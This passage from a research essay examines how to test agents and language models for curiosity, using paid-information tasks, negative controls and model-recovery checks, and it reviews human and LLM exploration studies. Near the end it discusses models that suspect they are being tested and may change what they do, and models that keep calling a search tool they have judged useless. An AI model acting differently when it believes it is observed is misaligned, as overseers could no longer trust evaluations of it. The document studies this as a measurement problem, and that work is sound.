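Researchers disagree about what such large sacrifices mean. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* treats them as a strong reason to suspect that reducing uncertainty is itself rewarding. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* also finds the good-cue explanation less convincing when an animal gives up a lot of food, because the cue would have to be worth much more than an actual reward. This objection is weaker for artificial agents, because a designer can make a cue as attractive as they like.

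An experimenter can test whether an agent is attracted to cues for good outcomes by having the informative option show a cue only before a bad outcome. An information-gain agent should give up as much reward for this option as before, because the absence of the cue is just as informative. According to *To know or not to know?*, rats still prefer the informative option when no conspicuous signal announces food, but pigeons don't seem interested when only bad outcomes have a clear signal.

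Beierholm and Dayan (2010), in *Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction in 'Observing Behavior'*, instead trace the preference to how the agent learns to value the uninformative cue. Their simulated agent has to keep its place in the task in working memory during the wait, and is more likely to lose it when it expects little reward. After a lapse, the uninformative cue gets no credit for any reward that follows, so the agent learns to undervalue it.

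In an invented example, the agent loses its place 2% of the time after a good cue, 20% after an uninformative one and 60% after a bad one. Lapses after a bad cue don't change the value it learns, because no reward was coming. For a prize of 1 point at even odds, the agent learns a value of 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 points for the informative option and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points for the uninformative one. It would give up as much as 0.09 points for information, although both options yield half a point on average.

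The model reproduced the main features of the choices that Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's two monkeys made. It also changed its preference about as slowly as they did when the colours switched meaning, so swapping the colours does not reveal this mechanism. However, those monkeys gave up no water for information, and Beierholm and Dayan expect the effect to be modest. Iigaya and colleagues say that recordings from the lateral habenula, a brain region that responds to disappointing news, do not support the explanation.

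Testing with punishments doesn't clearly show whether memory lapses cause an agent to pay for information, because the prediction depends on how expected punishment affects attention. The simulated agent prefers uninformative cues if an expected punishment holds its attention as well as an expected reward does, but it still prefers informative ones if its attention simply falls as the expected outcome gets worse. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can instead supply the current cue and the time remaining at every step, so that the agent has nothing to remember. If memory lapses were the cause, the agent should then stop paying.

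### Optimistic starting values

A learning agent needs an initial estimate of what each option is worth. Designers sometimes set these estimates too high so that disappointing results make the agent try other options. The agent then explores without a curiosity bonus, and some of this exploration can look like giving up reward for information.

Suppose an ordinary lever gives 10 points and an informative one gives 9. The agent starts with an estimate of 20 for each, always pulls the lever with the higher estimate, and after each pull moves that lever's estimate a tenth of the way towards the points it received. It pulls the informative lever on five of its first ten turns and 23 times in total. The last of these pulls, on turn 69, lowers the estimate for that lever below 10, and the agent never chooses it again.

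The experimenter can identify the optimistic agent by letting it practise until its choices settle. The experimenter can also add a third lever that gives 9 points but shows only random pictures. The optimistic agent will try this lever about as often as the informative lever.

Starting values can also mislead in less obvious ways. Beierholm and Dayan's simulated agent initially chose information too often when its starting estimates were too low, and too rarely when they were too high. In their model the underlying preference is small and develops slowly, so the starting values can dominate early choices.

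### Habits from places where information paid

An agent may also buy useless information because buying information was a good policy during training. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a general reason to expect this. Free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that plans correctly, because the agent can always ignore it. An agent trained on many tasks may therefore learn to gather information whenever it can.

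Such a habit can survive even when information has a price. Suppose that in nine training rounds out of ten, a cue that costs 0.05 points helps the agent win an extra 0.25, and in the tenth it is useless. If the agent can't tell the rounds apart, buying the cue every time gains it an average of 0.175 points per round. Now suppose a paid-information test uses only rounds in which the cue is useless. If the experimenter has frozen the agent's weights and its memory doesn't let it adapt, the agent keeps buying the cue and loses 0.05 points each time.

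Agents have shown similar behaviour with objects instead of information. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent received a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and learned to collect as many keys as possible while only sometimes visiting chests. This strategy worked badly in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that could pick up apples and shields that protected it from monsters. After training only on short episodes, it collected more shields and fewer apples in long episodes than an agent trained on long ones.

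An agent's behavior in training may not show whether it seeks something for its own sake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys in themselves behaves almost like one that values only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours for keys it cannot use.

Language models can acquire a similar habit when they learn to use tools. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found that training that rewarded only correct answers gradually increased tool calls, eventually by 65%. When they also rewarded efficiency, tool calls fell by more than 60% with no loss of accuracy. *SAAS* (2026) also attributes unnecessary searching to rewards based only on the final answer.

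In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* by Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), language models answered questions with a search tool that sometimes failed and returned irrelevant text. The researchers recorded some models' judgments of the search results. Those models correctly called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five useless results in a row on 284 questions. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right, but when they let it continue, it answered only one. Continuing to search lost it correct answers, though the basic prompt did not include the search limit or the rule that unanswered questions counted as wrong. Someone who measured only the number of searches and the points lost might mistake this behavior for curiosity.

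An agent that has learned to look whenever it can will still buy information when the outcome is already certain, so trials with certain outcomes reveal this habit. A habit of looking only when uncertain is much harder to distinguish from curiosity.

### Planners that misread the rules

Some agents plan how to gather information and value it only for the reward it will bring. Ambrogioni (2021), in *Knowledge is reward*, gives the example of an island with buried treasure, which is worth more to someone who knows the treasure is there. That person will dig instead of sunbathing. The agent's reward at each step is

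λ = r + γv(next) − v(now)

where r is the ordinary reward and v is what the agent could expect to earn if it stopped learning and acted on its current beliefs. The agent therefore gets a reward for useful discoveries, which makes the code look like a curiosity bonus. But the added terms have the form of the potential-based bonuses described earlier, which cancel over an episode. A planner of this kind that understands a paid-information test will pay nothing.

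A planner that misunderstands the test may pay for information. Suppose a lottery offers 1 point or nothing at even odds, and the planner thinks there is a 20% chance that the rules allow swaps. If they do, it expects each round to have a 50% chance of letting it swap a losing ticket for half a point. Advance notice of the result would be worth 0.25 points in a round with a swap, so the planner values it at 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.025 points and buys it at a price of 0.01. Each round without a swap makes the planner doubt more that swaps are allowed. After two purchases, it values the notice at only about 0.007 points and stops buying. A planner that also counts the value of learning the rules might buy for a little longer.

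People make this kind of mistake even after clear instructions. Across four experiments, van Lieshout and colleagues excluded five of 146 participants because they wrongly believed they could influence the lottery. Language models can also misjudge what they need. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it almost always solved without tools. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models search even for answers that nobody knows.

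The experimenter can ask people what they believed, or let the subject practise until it has seen that the information has no use. It also helps to look at how much the subject will pay. In this example, the information could never be worth more than 0.25 points, even if a swap were available every time. Confusion about the swap could therefore explain why a planner pays up to 0.25 points, but not why it pays more.

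### Building negative controls

Each of these agents can serve as a negative control if the experimenter knows why it pays for information. The table lists predictions for a test with a new lottery in each round, based on the agents' mechanisms rather than on measurements. The predictions assume that the first four agents have learned each version of the task, that the habitual agent's weights are frozen, and that the information-gain agent's bonus covers the gambles it rejects as well as those it accepts.

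| Does the agent pay for information? | Outcomes are losses | Rejected gamble | Prize is worth nothing | Outcome already certain | Usual task, after long practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain about the hidden outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Savours prizes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Likes good cues | Unclear | No | No | No | Yes |
| Loses its place | Unclear | No | No | No | Yes |
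| Optimistic starting values | At first | At first | At first | At first | No |
| Habit of always looking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planner that misreads the rules | At first | At first | No | No | No |

Most of the incurious agents differ from the information-gain agent in several columns. Making the prize worthless removes the reason to savour it, but it may also reduce a curious person's interest. In *When knowledge hurts*, people accepted high pain on nearly half of trials to learn the result of a coin flip early, and they wanted the information more when more was at stake. A subject that stops paying when the prize becomes worthless may therefore still be curious.

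The negative controls should be hard to distinguish from the positive controls in the basic task. For example, an information-gain agent with a bonus weight of 0.3 and a savouring agent with cA of about 0.115 will both pay up to 0.029 points in the 10-step task, so the test can't separate them by price alone.

Zhang and colleagues used a negative control to find a fault in their own measure of whether models stop searching because useless results have accumulated. The measure compared how often a model stopped after four or five failed searches in a row with how often it stopped after one or two. The control, a simulated agent that decided when to stop based only on the step number, scored as high as +0.5 because long runs of failures tend to come later. The researchers then compared models at the same step, after histories with different amounts of useless evidence, which should give such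 an agent a score of zero. When they told Qwen3-32B its search limit, it scored +0.32 on the first measure and 0.00 on the second. Without the control, they could have concluded that the model was responding to the evidence.

The experimenter should report specificity separately for each kind of control. If a test correctly classifies all 400 zero-weight agents as not curious, but only 20 of 100 savouring agents, its overall specificity is 84% while its specificity for savouring agents is 20%. Adding more zero-weight agents would raise the overall figure without improving the test.

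Retesting subjects on a different task can give much stronger evidence of curiosity than repeating the same task. In the earlier example, 90 curious and 180 incurious subjects out of 1,000 pass the first test. Suppose all 180 are savouring subjects, and a second test with losses is passed by 90% of the curious subjects and 10% of the savouring ones. Then 81 curious and 18 savouring subjects pass both tests, so the probability that a subject who passes is curious rises from 33% after the first test to 82% after the second.

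### When information used to be useful

Better controls alone cannot settle how to classify an agent that has learned a selective habit of seeking information. Suppose an agent has never received a curiosity bonus, but training has rewarded it for using information in thousands of different tasks, and it now seeks answers whenever it is uncertain, even when they are useless. Whether it belongs among the negative controls depends on what counts as curiosity.

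One answer is that the agent isn't curious, since it seeks information only because it learned that information leads to reward. In this view, it is applying a useful rule where the rule no longer helps, like the agent that collects too many keys. If it could learn during the test, it might stop seeking answers that didn't help. Counting every such habit as curiosity would also make it hard to exclude a model that keeps using a search tool whose results it describes as useless.

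The other answer is that the agent is curious. As the earlier comparison with hunger showed, a desire for knowledge itself can arise because it is useful. If usefulness ruled out curiosity, it might rule out most human curiosity too, since *To know or not to know?* suggests that knowledge with no immediate use may help people solve problems later. Designers also add curiosity bonuses largely because exploration helps agents find extrinsic reward, so a bonus has a useful origin too, through the designers' choice.

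The second answer fits better with treating a drive as a disposition of the finished agent. On this view, an agent can reasonably be called curious, even with a bonus weight of zero, if it seeks answers from unfamiliar sources, loses interest once it has them, and keeps seeking answers after it has had a chance to learn that they bring no reward. An agent that buys every cue, including cues for things it already knows, does not qualify. The experimenter cannot be confident whether agents in between have the drive, and should leave them out when calculating sensitivity and specificity.

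## Experiments that checked their analysis on simulated agents

Psychologists already check their methods on agents with known motives, although they usually check a statistical analysis rather than a test for curiosity. To find out what drives people's choices, they write a model for each possible motive and see which model fits the choices best. They can then use each model to simulate choices and see whether the analysis identifies the motive behind them. Researchers now run similar checks on language models with a planted motive, but the practice is older in research on people.

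### Parameter recovery and model recovery

Parameter recovery tests whether an analysis can measure the strength of a motive. The researcher picks a value for a parameter, such as the bonus weight, simulates an agent with that value, fits the model to the agent's choices and compares the estimate with the original value. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports such a check on 200 simulated data sets. For the best model, true and estimated values correlated at 0.948 for one parameter and 0.996 for the other.

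A high correlation can hide a failure to detect weak motives. Suppose an experimenter wants to estimate the maximum price an agent will pay for information. The agent makes 200 choices at prices near that maximum, and its choices follow the logistic curve described earlier with β = 5. If the experimenter knows β, the standard error of the estimate is about

2 / (β√n) = 2 / (5 × √200) ≈ 0.028 points

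If the agents' true maximum prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1 point, the correlation between true and estimated prices would be about 0.995. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 points, it would be about 0.71, although the analysis is equally precise. The agent with a bonus weight of 0.3 in the 10-step early-cue task would pay at most 0.029 points, so the analysis would often fail to distinguish it from an agent with no interest in the information. The experimenter should therefore report the size of the errors as well as the correlation.

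Model recovery tests whether the analysis can tell different motives apart. The researcher simulates agents from every candidate model, fits all the models to each agent's choices and counts how often each model wins. The results form a confusion matrix. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, define its entries as the probability that one model best fits the data that another model simulated. Here is an invented example with 100 agents of each kind:

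| True motive | Novelty fits best | Information gain fits best | No bonus fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Information gain | 15 | 65 | 20 |
| No bonus | 1 | 9 | 90 |

The analysis identifies 65 of the 100 information-gain agents, a sensitivity of 65%. It wrongly reports information gain for 17 of the 200 other agents, so its specificity for that motive is 91.5%.

With a real subject, the researcher knows which model fits best and has to infer the subject's motive from that. Wilson and Collins use the term "inversion matrix" for a table that gives the probability of each motive for each best-fitting model. In this example, if the three motives are equally common, a subject best fit by the information-gain model has a 65 in 82 (79%) chance of seeking information gain. If 80% of subjects have no bonus and 10% have each of the other two motives, the chance is only 45%.

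Even a perfect confusion matrix covers only the models the researcher included. The table omits the savouring agent, which gets reward from anticipating prizes and places no value on information. The analysis would still have to assign this agent one of the three motives, and in an early-cue task it might well assign information gain.

Adding a savouring model would help only if the task made the two agents behave differently. *Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease* points out that when a simple model and a complex one can generate the same data, a good analysis will always pick the simple one, so it will appear to fail whenever the data came from the complex one. The experimenter should then change the task, since no analysis of the same choices could do better. It is best to run this recovery check before collecting any data, and the paper compares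 doing so to calculating how many participants a study needs.

### A task with a random region

An early check of this kind on human exploration covered only one motive, novelty-seeking. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) had 12 people search for a goal picture by clicking buttons that led from one picture to the next. People needed 118 actions on average, while random clicking would have taken about 10,000. In the model that best explained their choices, agents seek novel pictures and learn faster after surprising events. The researchers then used this model to simulate three sets of 12 participants, and each time their analysis correctly identified it over its three strongest competitors. This shows that the analysis can detect novelty-seeking, but not that it would reject novelty-seeking in participants with a different motive, because no such participants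 were simulated.

The task's layout also posed a problem for studying curiosity. People had seen the pictures nearest the goal least often, so seeking novelty was a good way to find the goal.

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. Their environment had 61 pictures, or states. Six formed a path to a goal, two were traps that led back to the start of the path, and three were goals. The other 50 made up a random region, which people could enter from the fourth picture on the path. Inside it, two of the three buttons took people to another of the 50 pictures at random, like changing channels on the noisy television, and the third led back to the path.

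Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that the three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not that two were practically impossible to reach. The value of the reachable goal was chosen at random for each person. Someone who found the 2-franc goal had a good reason to keep looking for a better one, while someone who found the 4-franc goal had nothing to gain by searching further. The researchers recruited 63 people and excluded six who did not finish or took far longer than the rest of their group. That left 57 people, with 21 in the 2-franc group, 19 in the 3-franc group and 17 in the 4-franc group.

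The researchers compared four algorithms. The first three earned an intrinsic reward for novelty, surprise or information gain:

novelty = −log p(s′)

surprise = −log p(s′ | s, a)

information gain = D(old estimate ‖ new estimate)

Here p(s′) is how often the agent has seen picture s′ so far, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability it assigned to seeing s′ after pressing button a at picture s. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's estimates of where a button leads before and after it sees the result. The fourth algorithm had no intrinsic reward and explored only because it started with optimistic estimates of the extrinsic reward.

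A hypothetical example shows why the random region separates these motives. Suppose an agent has spent half its time there, so that each of the 50 pictures makes up 1% of everything it has seen, while the picture at the entrance makes up 10%. A random picture then has a novelty of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for the entrance picture. A random jump also carries log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, of surprise, while a familiar step along the path carries almost none. Agents that seek novelty or surprise therefore still have a reason to enter the region. An agent that seeks information gain no longer does, because it already knows that the jumps are random and would learn almost nothing from another one.

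In *Supplementary materials to “Novelty as a drive of human exploration”*, the researchers confirmed this with simulated agents that sought only intrinsic reward, 500 of each kind. Information-gain agents found the goal fastest, in a median of 57 actions, compared with 68 for novelty, 74 for surprise and 236 for random choice. In later episodes, the information-gain agents spent less and less time in the random region, while the novelty and surprise agents spent more. By the fifth episode, more than half of the surprise agents failed to leave it within 3,000 actions.

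Without the random region, the task might not have separated surprise from information gain at all, as Aslanides and colleagues' formulas show. Modirshanechi and colleagues add that if every action has a fixed result and the agent believes this, both rewards for an action drop to zero after the agent tries it once.

### What people did

People who had found the 2-franc goal kept exploring the random region. The number of actions they took showed no clear trend over the last four episodes, with moderate evidence that it stayed constant (a Bayes factor of 3.7). Those who had found more valuable goals explored less, but some people in the 4-franc group still spent time in the random region. Getting lost is unlikely to fully explain this exploration, since 30 of the 57 participants could, at the end of the experiment, draw the complete path from the traps to the last picture before the goal.

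To identify the motive, the researchers gave each algorithm two sets of values, one for future extrinsic reward and one for future intrinsic reward. In simplified form, the probability of choosing action a was proportional to

exp(β_ext Q_ext(a) + β_int Q_int(a))

where Q is the value of the action and each β sets how strongly that value affects the choice. The ratio of β_int to β_ext plays the role of the bonus weight. The researchers let these numbers differ between the three groups, and between the first episode and the rest. They fitted each algorithm to two thirds of the participants and scored it on how well it predicted the choices of the remaining third, so that an algorithm could not win merely by having more parameters to adjust.

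Novelty-seeking was by far the best description of most participants, followed by information gain. Novelty-seeking also fit best in each group. It predicted just over 40% of actions in the first episode and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for random guessing. When the researchers simulated new participants from the fitted algorithms, the novelty-seekers behaved most like people on 43 statistics, though the match was far from perfect.

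### What the recovery check established

For each of the four algorithms, the researchers simulated five groups of 60 agents and ran the same analysis on them, and it identified the right algorithm every time. This check is stronger than the one by Xu and colleagues because it includes negative controls. The analysis did not classify the simulated agents as novelty-seeking when they sought surprise, information gain or only money. The result for people is therefore unlikely to come from an analysis that finds novelty-seeking regardless of the data.

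However, with only five groups per algorithm, an analysis that missed a given motive 45% of the time would still identify it in all five about 5% of the time. The check also used groups in which every agent had the same motive, so it does not show how often the analysis would identify a single agent's motive, which an experimenter with one language model would need to know.

The researchers made recovery easier in two ways. They simulated agents using parameters fitted to people, and they started each new fit from estimates based on the human data, so the fit of the right algorithm began close to the right answer. Realistic parameters make sense for checking a result about people, but they don't show whether the analysis would detect a much weaker drive. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* describes a broader check, with 200 virtual participants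 per model and parameters drawn at random from a wide range. The broader check is more useful for a curiosity test because nobody knows how strong a language model's drive might be.

The four algorithms also leave out some plausible motives. None combines novelty and information gain, for instance. The comparison with the algorithm without intrinsic reward tests only whether optimism about money, the extrinsic reward, is enough to explain people's behaviour, because the three curious algorithms can also explore through that optimism after the first episode. Modirshanechi and colleagues warn that the poor fit of the algorithm without intrinsic reward is not evidence that people do without optimism.

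The researchers' most important caution concerns the number of adjustable parameters, which was 27 in each curious algorithm and 19 in the one without intrinsic reward. They describe the algorithms as tools for summarising thousands of choices with about 30 numbers, and say they cannot confidently claim that the winning one reflects how people actually think. Recovery cannot settle that question, because it shows that the analysis can recognise a novelty-seeking algorithm among four candidates, but people may think in a way that none of the four describes.

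The main limitation for a paid-information test is that the task set no explicit price on information. Exploring took time and effort, but the researchers did not vary how much of either it required, and a person in the 4-franc group who lingered among the random pictures still received 4 francs at the end. The experiment therefore does not show the most a person would pay for information. Some of the people who lingered may have been looking for a shortcut, or may have been in no hurry. The researchers say it is unclear whether the same drive operates in tasks where people choose non-instrumental information.

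Charging for the random pictures would make the task more like a paid-information test. At 0.05 francs per picture, a person in the 4-franc group who looked at ten would give up an eighth of the prize. The experimenter could first run the simulated agents at several prices to see whether the analysis still identifies their motives when exploring costs money.

### Why noise traps some information-gain agents

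In these simulations, information-gain agents stopped seeking out the random region. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a wider range of environments. They generated 100-state mazes, some with a room where actions led to a random neighbouring state, and simulated agents with six different intrinsic rewards. During 10,000 steps in mazes with several kinds of room, surprise agents came to spend much of their time in the random room, while novelty agents spread their visits almost evenly. Information-gain agents explored effectively, then chose actions increasingly at random as their reward fell to zero.

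The researchers fitted no models to the agents' choices, so the study did not include a recovery check. It shows that known motives can produce different behaviour, but an analysis still has to detect the difference, which may be harder than the behaviour suggests. When the researchers calculated the rewards that an agent acting at random in the mazes would have received, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87 while the agent was still learning. Both rewards are high for unfamiliar actions and low for familiar, predictable ones. To separate them, an experimenter has to look at moments when they differ, such as a random jump whose odds the agent has already learned.

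Gruaz and colleagues also found that which reward worked best depended on the layout. Novelty agents were among the best at discovering new states when most of the states lay in a line, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, but among the worst when a branching tree replaced the line. Gruaz and colleagues suggest repeating the human experiment in a branching environment, since the linear layout may be part of the reason people look like novelty-seekers.

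Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, report that noise traps information-gain agents. Their first agent explored a grid containing slippery ice, which made the results of its moves random, and lava, which killed it. The information-gain version discovered more of the grid than any other version, but it kept returning to the ice and often slid into the lava. The researchers attribute this to its attempts to predict the ice perfectly.

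This agent learned in much the same way as the agents in *Merits of Curiosity*, so the difference probably has a lot to do with how it chose its actions. Suppose a patch of ice sends the agent left or right with equal probability, and the agent estimates the odds by counting. After five slips each way, one more slip moves its estimate from 50% to about 55%, an information gain of 0.006 bits. After 50 slips each way, the gain from the next slip is only 0.00007 bits. On ordinary floor, where each action has a fixed result, the gain shrinks even faster. Mantiuk and colleagues' agent always took the action with the highest value, so it could keep choosing the ice even when the difference in value was tiny. Gruaz and colleagues used a rule that makes choices nearly random when the values are nearly equal, so a tiny remaining bonus had almost no effect.

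The environments also differed in risk. An agent could die when it visited the ice, but a random room in *Merits of Curiosity* was harmless. Two agents equally interested in noise would therefore have looked very different in the two studies.

The second agent that Mantiuk and colleagues tested differs more fundamentally. It learned a compressed description of what it saw, called a hidden state, and its reward measured how far each new picture changed its beliefs about the current hidden state, not its beliefs about how the world works. A wall that moves at random therefore keeps rewarding it, as the noisy television does for a prediction-error agent. In one environment with randomly moving walls, the agent fixated on them and seldom reached the goal.

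| Information-gain agent | What the reward measures | How it chooses | Response to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirshanechi and colleagues | Changes in beliefs about how the world works | Nearly at random when values are close | Loses interest |
| Gruaz and colleagues | Changes in beliefs about how the world works | Nearly at random when values are close | Loses interest |
| Mantiuk and colleagues, first agent | Changes in beliefs about how the world works | Always takes the highest value | Keeps returning to the ice |
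| Mantiuk and colleagues, second agent | Changes in beliefs about the current hidden state | Follows a learned policy | Fixates on moving walls |

Applying the formulas of Modirshanechi and colleagues to the second agent might well identify its motive as surprise-seeking, even though the agent's designers call its reward "information gain". Whether this is an error depends on which beliefs the analysis is meant to cover.

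The second agent's weakness is that random results never stop rewarding it. This could be useful in a paid-information test, where each lottery has a new random result and so gives the agent a lasting reason to pay to learn it early. But the agent's reward covers everything in its hidden state, not just the prize. If the uninformative option showed random pictures and the hidden state recorded them, the agent would turn down the information even when it was free, as a prediction-error agent would.

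## Whether a test validated on small agents works on language models

The third premise of the argument is that a test's success on reinforcement learning agents is some evidence of how it will perform on language models. Checking this directly would require language models already known to be curious or incurious, which the studies described below did not have. However, the studies show several ways that language models, unlike small agents, can produce misleading results.

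### What researchers have tried on language models

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* placed a complete solution to each task where the model was likely to come across it, such as a file called solution.sh in its working directory, and recorded whether the model opened or ran it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.5% of runs but called the command in only 0.5%.

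Using the solution would have raised the model's score without requiring it to give up any points, so this is nearly the opposite of a test in which an agent gives up points for information. Even an agent trying only to score points should have used it. The models seem mostly to have overlooked it. When they saw the solution and did not use it, their written reasoning typically did not mention it, and when the researchers put it directly in the prompt, the models used it and solved more tasks. Models also used the solutions more often when they reasoned more. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solutions it had seen 18% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 46% at its highest.

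A language model could overlook an offer of useless information and so appear incurious. A small agent is less likely to, because it has learned what each option does over thousands of training rounds. The experimenter should put the offer in the language model's prompt on every round and check that the model can restate the terms.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Did Apple Fall*, came closer to making models give up a reward for information. Their models completed 60 nine-letter words with two or four letters missing to earn a bonus, and could then ask to see the correct answer. The main text says that seeing the answer does not affect any reward, but the prompt in the appendix warns that the model will lose part of its bonus. The prompt doesn't state how much, so even if the models saw it, nobody can work out the most they would have given up to see an answer.

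The prompt also warns the model that its guess may be wrong and asks whether it needs to check. A model might take this as a chance to correct the guess and save its bonus. Two of the four possible replies say the model knows or may know the answer, so the task partly measures confidence.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models a 24-item curiosity questionnaire. GPT-4o rated itself 6.58 out of 7 on enjoyment of new experiences and knowledge, compared with an average of 5.03 for people. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the models have no stable curiosity of their own. One reason is that the answers of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed substantially when they prompted it to act as a curious student or a human with no emotions. Another is that high curiosity scores became readable only in its last four layers. This second reason is weak without a positive control, because any number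 the model is about to write might become readable only near the output, whether or not curiosity produced it.

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, three Claude models moved between four rooms, which held messages about the model's favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. In one condition, after reading four messages, the model had to pay 20 coins to enter the favourite room, 2 to enter the room with criticism and 10 to enter either of the others. In another condition, the model earned coins from the rooms, with the fewest coming from its favourite. Across 90 sessions, the models' stated preferences correlated with their behaviour, although more closely in some models and conditions than in others.

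This is evidence about which topics models prefer, not about whether they seek answers to open questions. Paying may also have involved no sacrifice, because each model received 200 coins, enough for ten visits to its favourite room, and could spend them only on entry. The experiment also didn't include a model with known preferences. The researchers relied instead on agreement between separate measures, which is weaker evidence when one cause could produce both results. For example, a model playing a character who loves philosophy would say it loves philosophy and also spend coins on it.

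Research on exploration has come closer to using known controls. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) fits the same choice models to language models, people and standard algorithms playing slot-machine games. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) places language models on a scale alongside six statistical policies. A separate statistical model estimated the value of each candidate the subject could test next and how uncertain that value was, so the researchers could measure how strongly each subject favoured uncertain candidates. The known policies ranked in the expected order, with the greedy one near the bottom and those that favour uncertainty at the top. Reasoning language models ranked below every predictive policy tested. But exploration in this task is a way of finding better candidates, so the scale does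 not distinguish curiosity from good planning.

A task from research on people could make that distinction. In the horizon task, which *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) explains, the subject sees more results from one slot machine than from another and then chooses between them. In simplified form, the probability of choosing the less familiar machine is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ΔR + A)/σ))

Here ΔR is how many more points that machine has given on average so far, σ is the randomness of the subject's choices, and A is an information bonus in points. A subject with A = 3 is indifferent between the machines when the less familiar one has given 3 fewer points on average. The result of a choice can guide later choices, so it is useless when only one choice remains. A positive A in that case would mean that the subject gives up expected points to choose the less familiar machine. It might do so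 because it likes risk, so the task needs a separate check for risk-seeking.

| Experiment | Did information cost reward? | Was it useless for reward? | Was there a control with a known motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted solutions | No | No | No |
| Missing letters | Yes, according to the prompt | Yes, though a model might think otherwise | No |
| Rooms and coins | Coins with no other stated use | The rooms offered topics, not answers | No |
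| Slot machines | Yes, when the less familiar machine looked worse | No | Standard algorithms |
| Biochemical candidates | Yes, when an uncertain candidate looked worse | No | Six statistical policies |

### Prior knowledge

A language model may have already learned the fact the experimenter offers in training, and then even a very curious model has no reason to give anything up for it. The experimenter can avoid this by offering the result of a lottery that a computer draws during the test, because no training text contains it. The experimenter can also calculate the entropy of the result exactly.

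Option names are another problem. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that language models' existing word associations bias how they explore. A model might choose an option called "reveal" but ignore the same option if it were called "option 2", whereas an agent that sees only numbered buttons has no such associations. The experimenter can give the options meaningless labels and reassign them between sessions. If the model keeps choosing the same label after it moves to a different option, that is evidence that the model is responding to the label rather than to what the option does.

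Language models have also learned from text that clues in games tend to be useful, so a model may buy information even after being told that the information is useless. Small agents can reproduce this part of the problem, since the negative controls described earlier include agents that learned to buy information where it was useful. Prior knowledge is therefore a stronger reason to choose the materials and controls carefully than to reject small agents altogether.

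### Acting out what is expected

A harder objection to answer is that a language model, unlike a small agent, can take the offer as a hint or imitate curious people. The effect of persona prompts on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that a few words can easily change a model's account of itself. Training can also change it. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* reports that most of the models tried for its wellbeing questionnaire refused to answer questions about themselves, some of them 80–100% of the time. The paper points out that a model's claim to have feelings, or its denial, is not evidence if training rewarded the model for making it.

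Choices are better evidence than self-descriptions. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* reports that reasoning models' stated intention to explore did not correlate with how novel or rare their chosen candidates were. But a model playing a curious character can give up points in a game as easily as it can write that it loves learning.

The experimenter can vary the story while keeping the odds and prices the same, for example by presenting the lottery first as a psychology experiment and then as an accounting exercise. If the maximum price changes a great deal, the story has a large effect. A model that played a curious character in every story would still pass. Small agents cannot show whether a test would catch such a model, because they have no character to play. Checking this requires a language model with a planted motive. Researchers can already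 train one with a curiosity bonus, as *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) did with a novelty bonus of weight 0.1, though for a different purpose.

Language models also often suspect that they are being tested, and an offer to sell useless information is unusual enough to make them suspicious. This could make a model more or less likely to buy, depending on what it infers the experimenter wants.

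*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* examined whether agents left solutions unused because they suspected a trap. When an agent saw a solution and didn't use it, a second language model read the agent's subsequent reasoning and sorted the case into one of five categories, including suspicion of a trap. The paper concludes that the agents ignored the solutions and did not see them as traps. It adds that agents used more solutions when they reasoned for longer, which would be surprising if they were avoiding them deliberately. This method can detect suspicion only if the agent writes it down.

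In a paid-information test, the experimenter could tell the model in half of the sessions that it is being tested. If the model's maximum price for the information differed in those sessions, that would show that believing it is being tested affects what it will pay. If the price stayed the same, the belief might have no effect, or the model might have suspected a test in every session. Placing the offer inside ordinary work, as the researchers did with the planted solutions, would make the second explanation less likely.

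### Strong drives are easy cases

Detecting strong drives is little evidence that a test can detect weak ones. In the counterfactual task, with β = 5 in the logistic curve used earlier, an agent with a bonus weight of 0.3 asks for the result of a rejected even-odds gamble 82% of the time when the result is free, and an agent with a weight of 0.03 asks 54% of the time. With 50 free offers, a test for a significant difference from 50% will detect nearly every agent with the larger weight but fewer than one in ten with the smaller. Detecting the weaker drive four times out of five would take about 1,400 offers.

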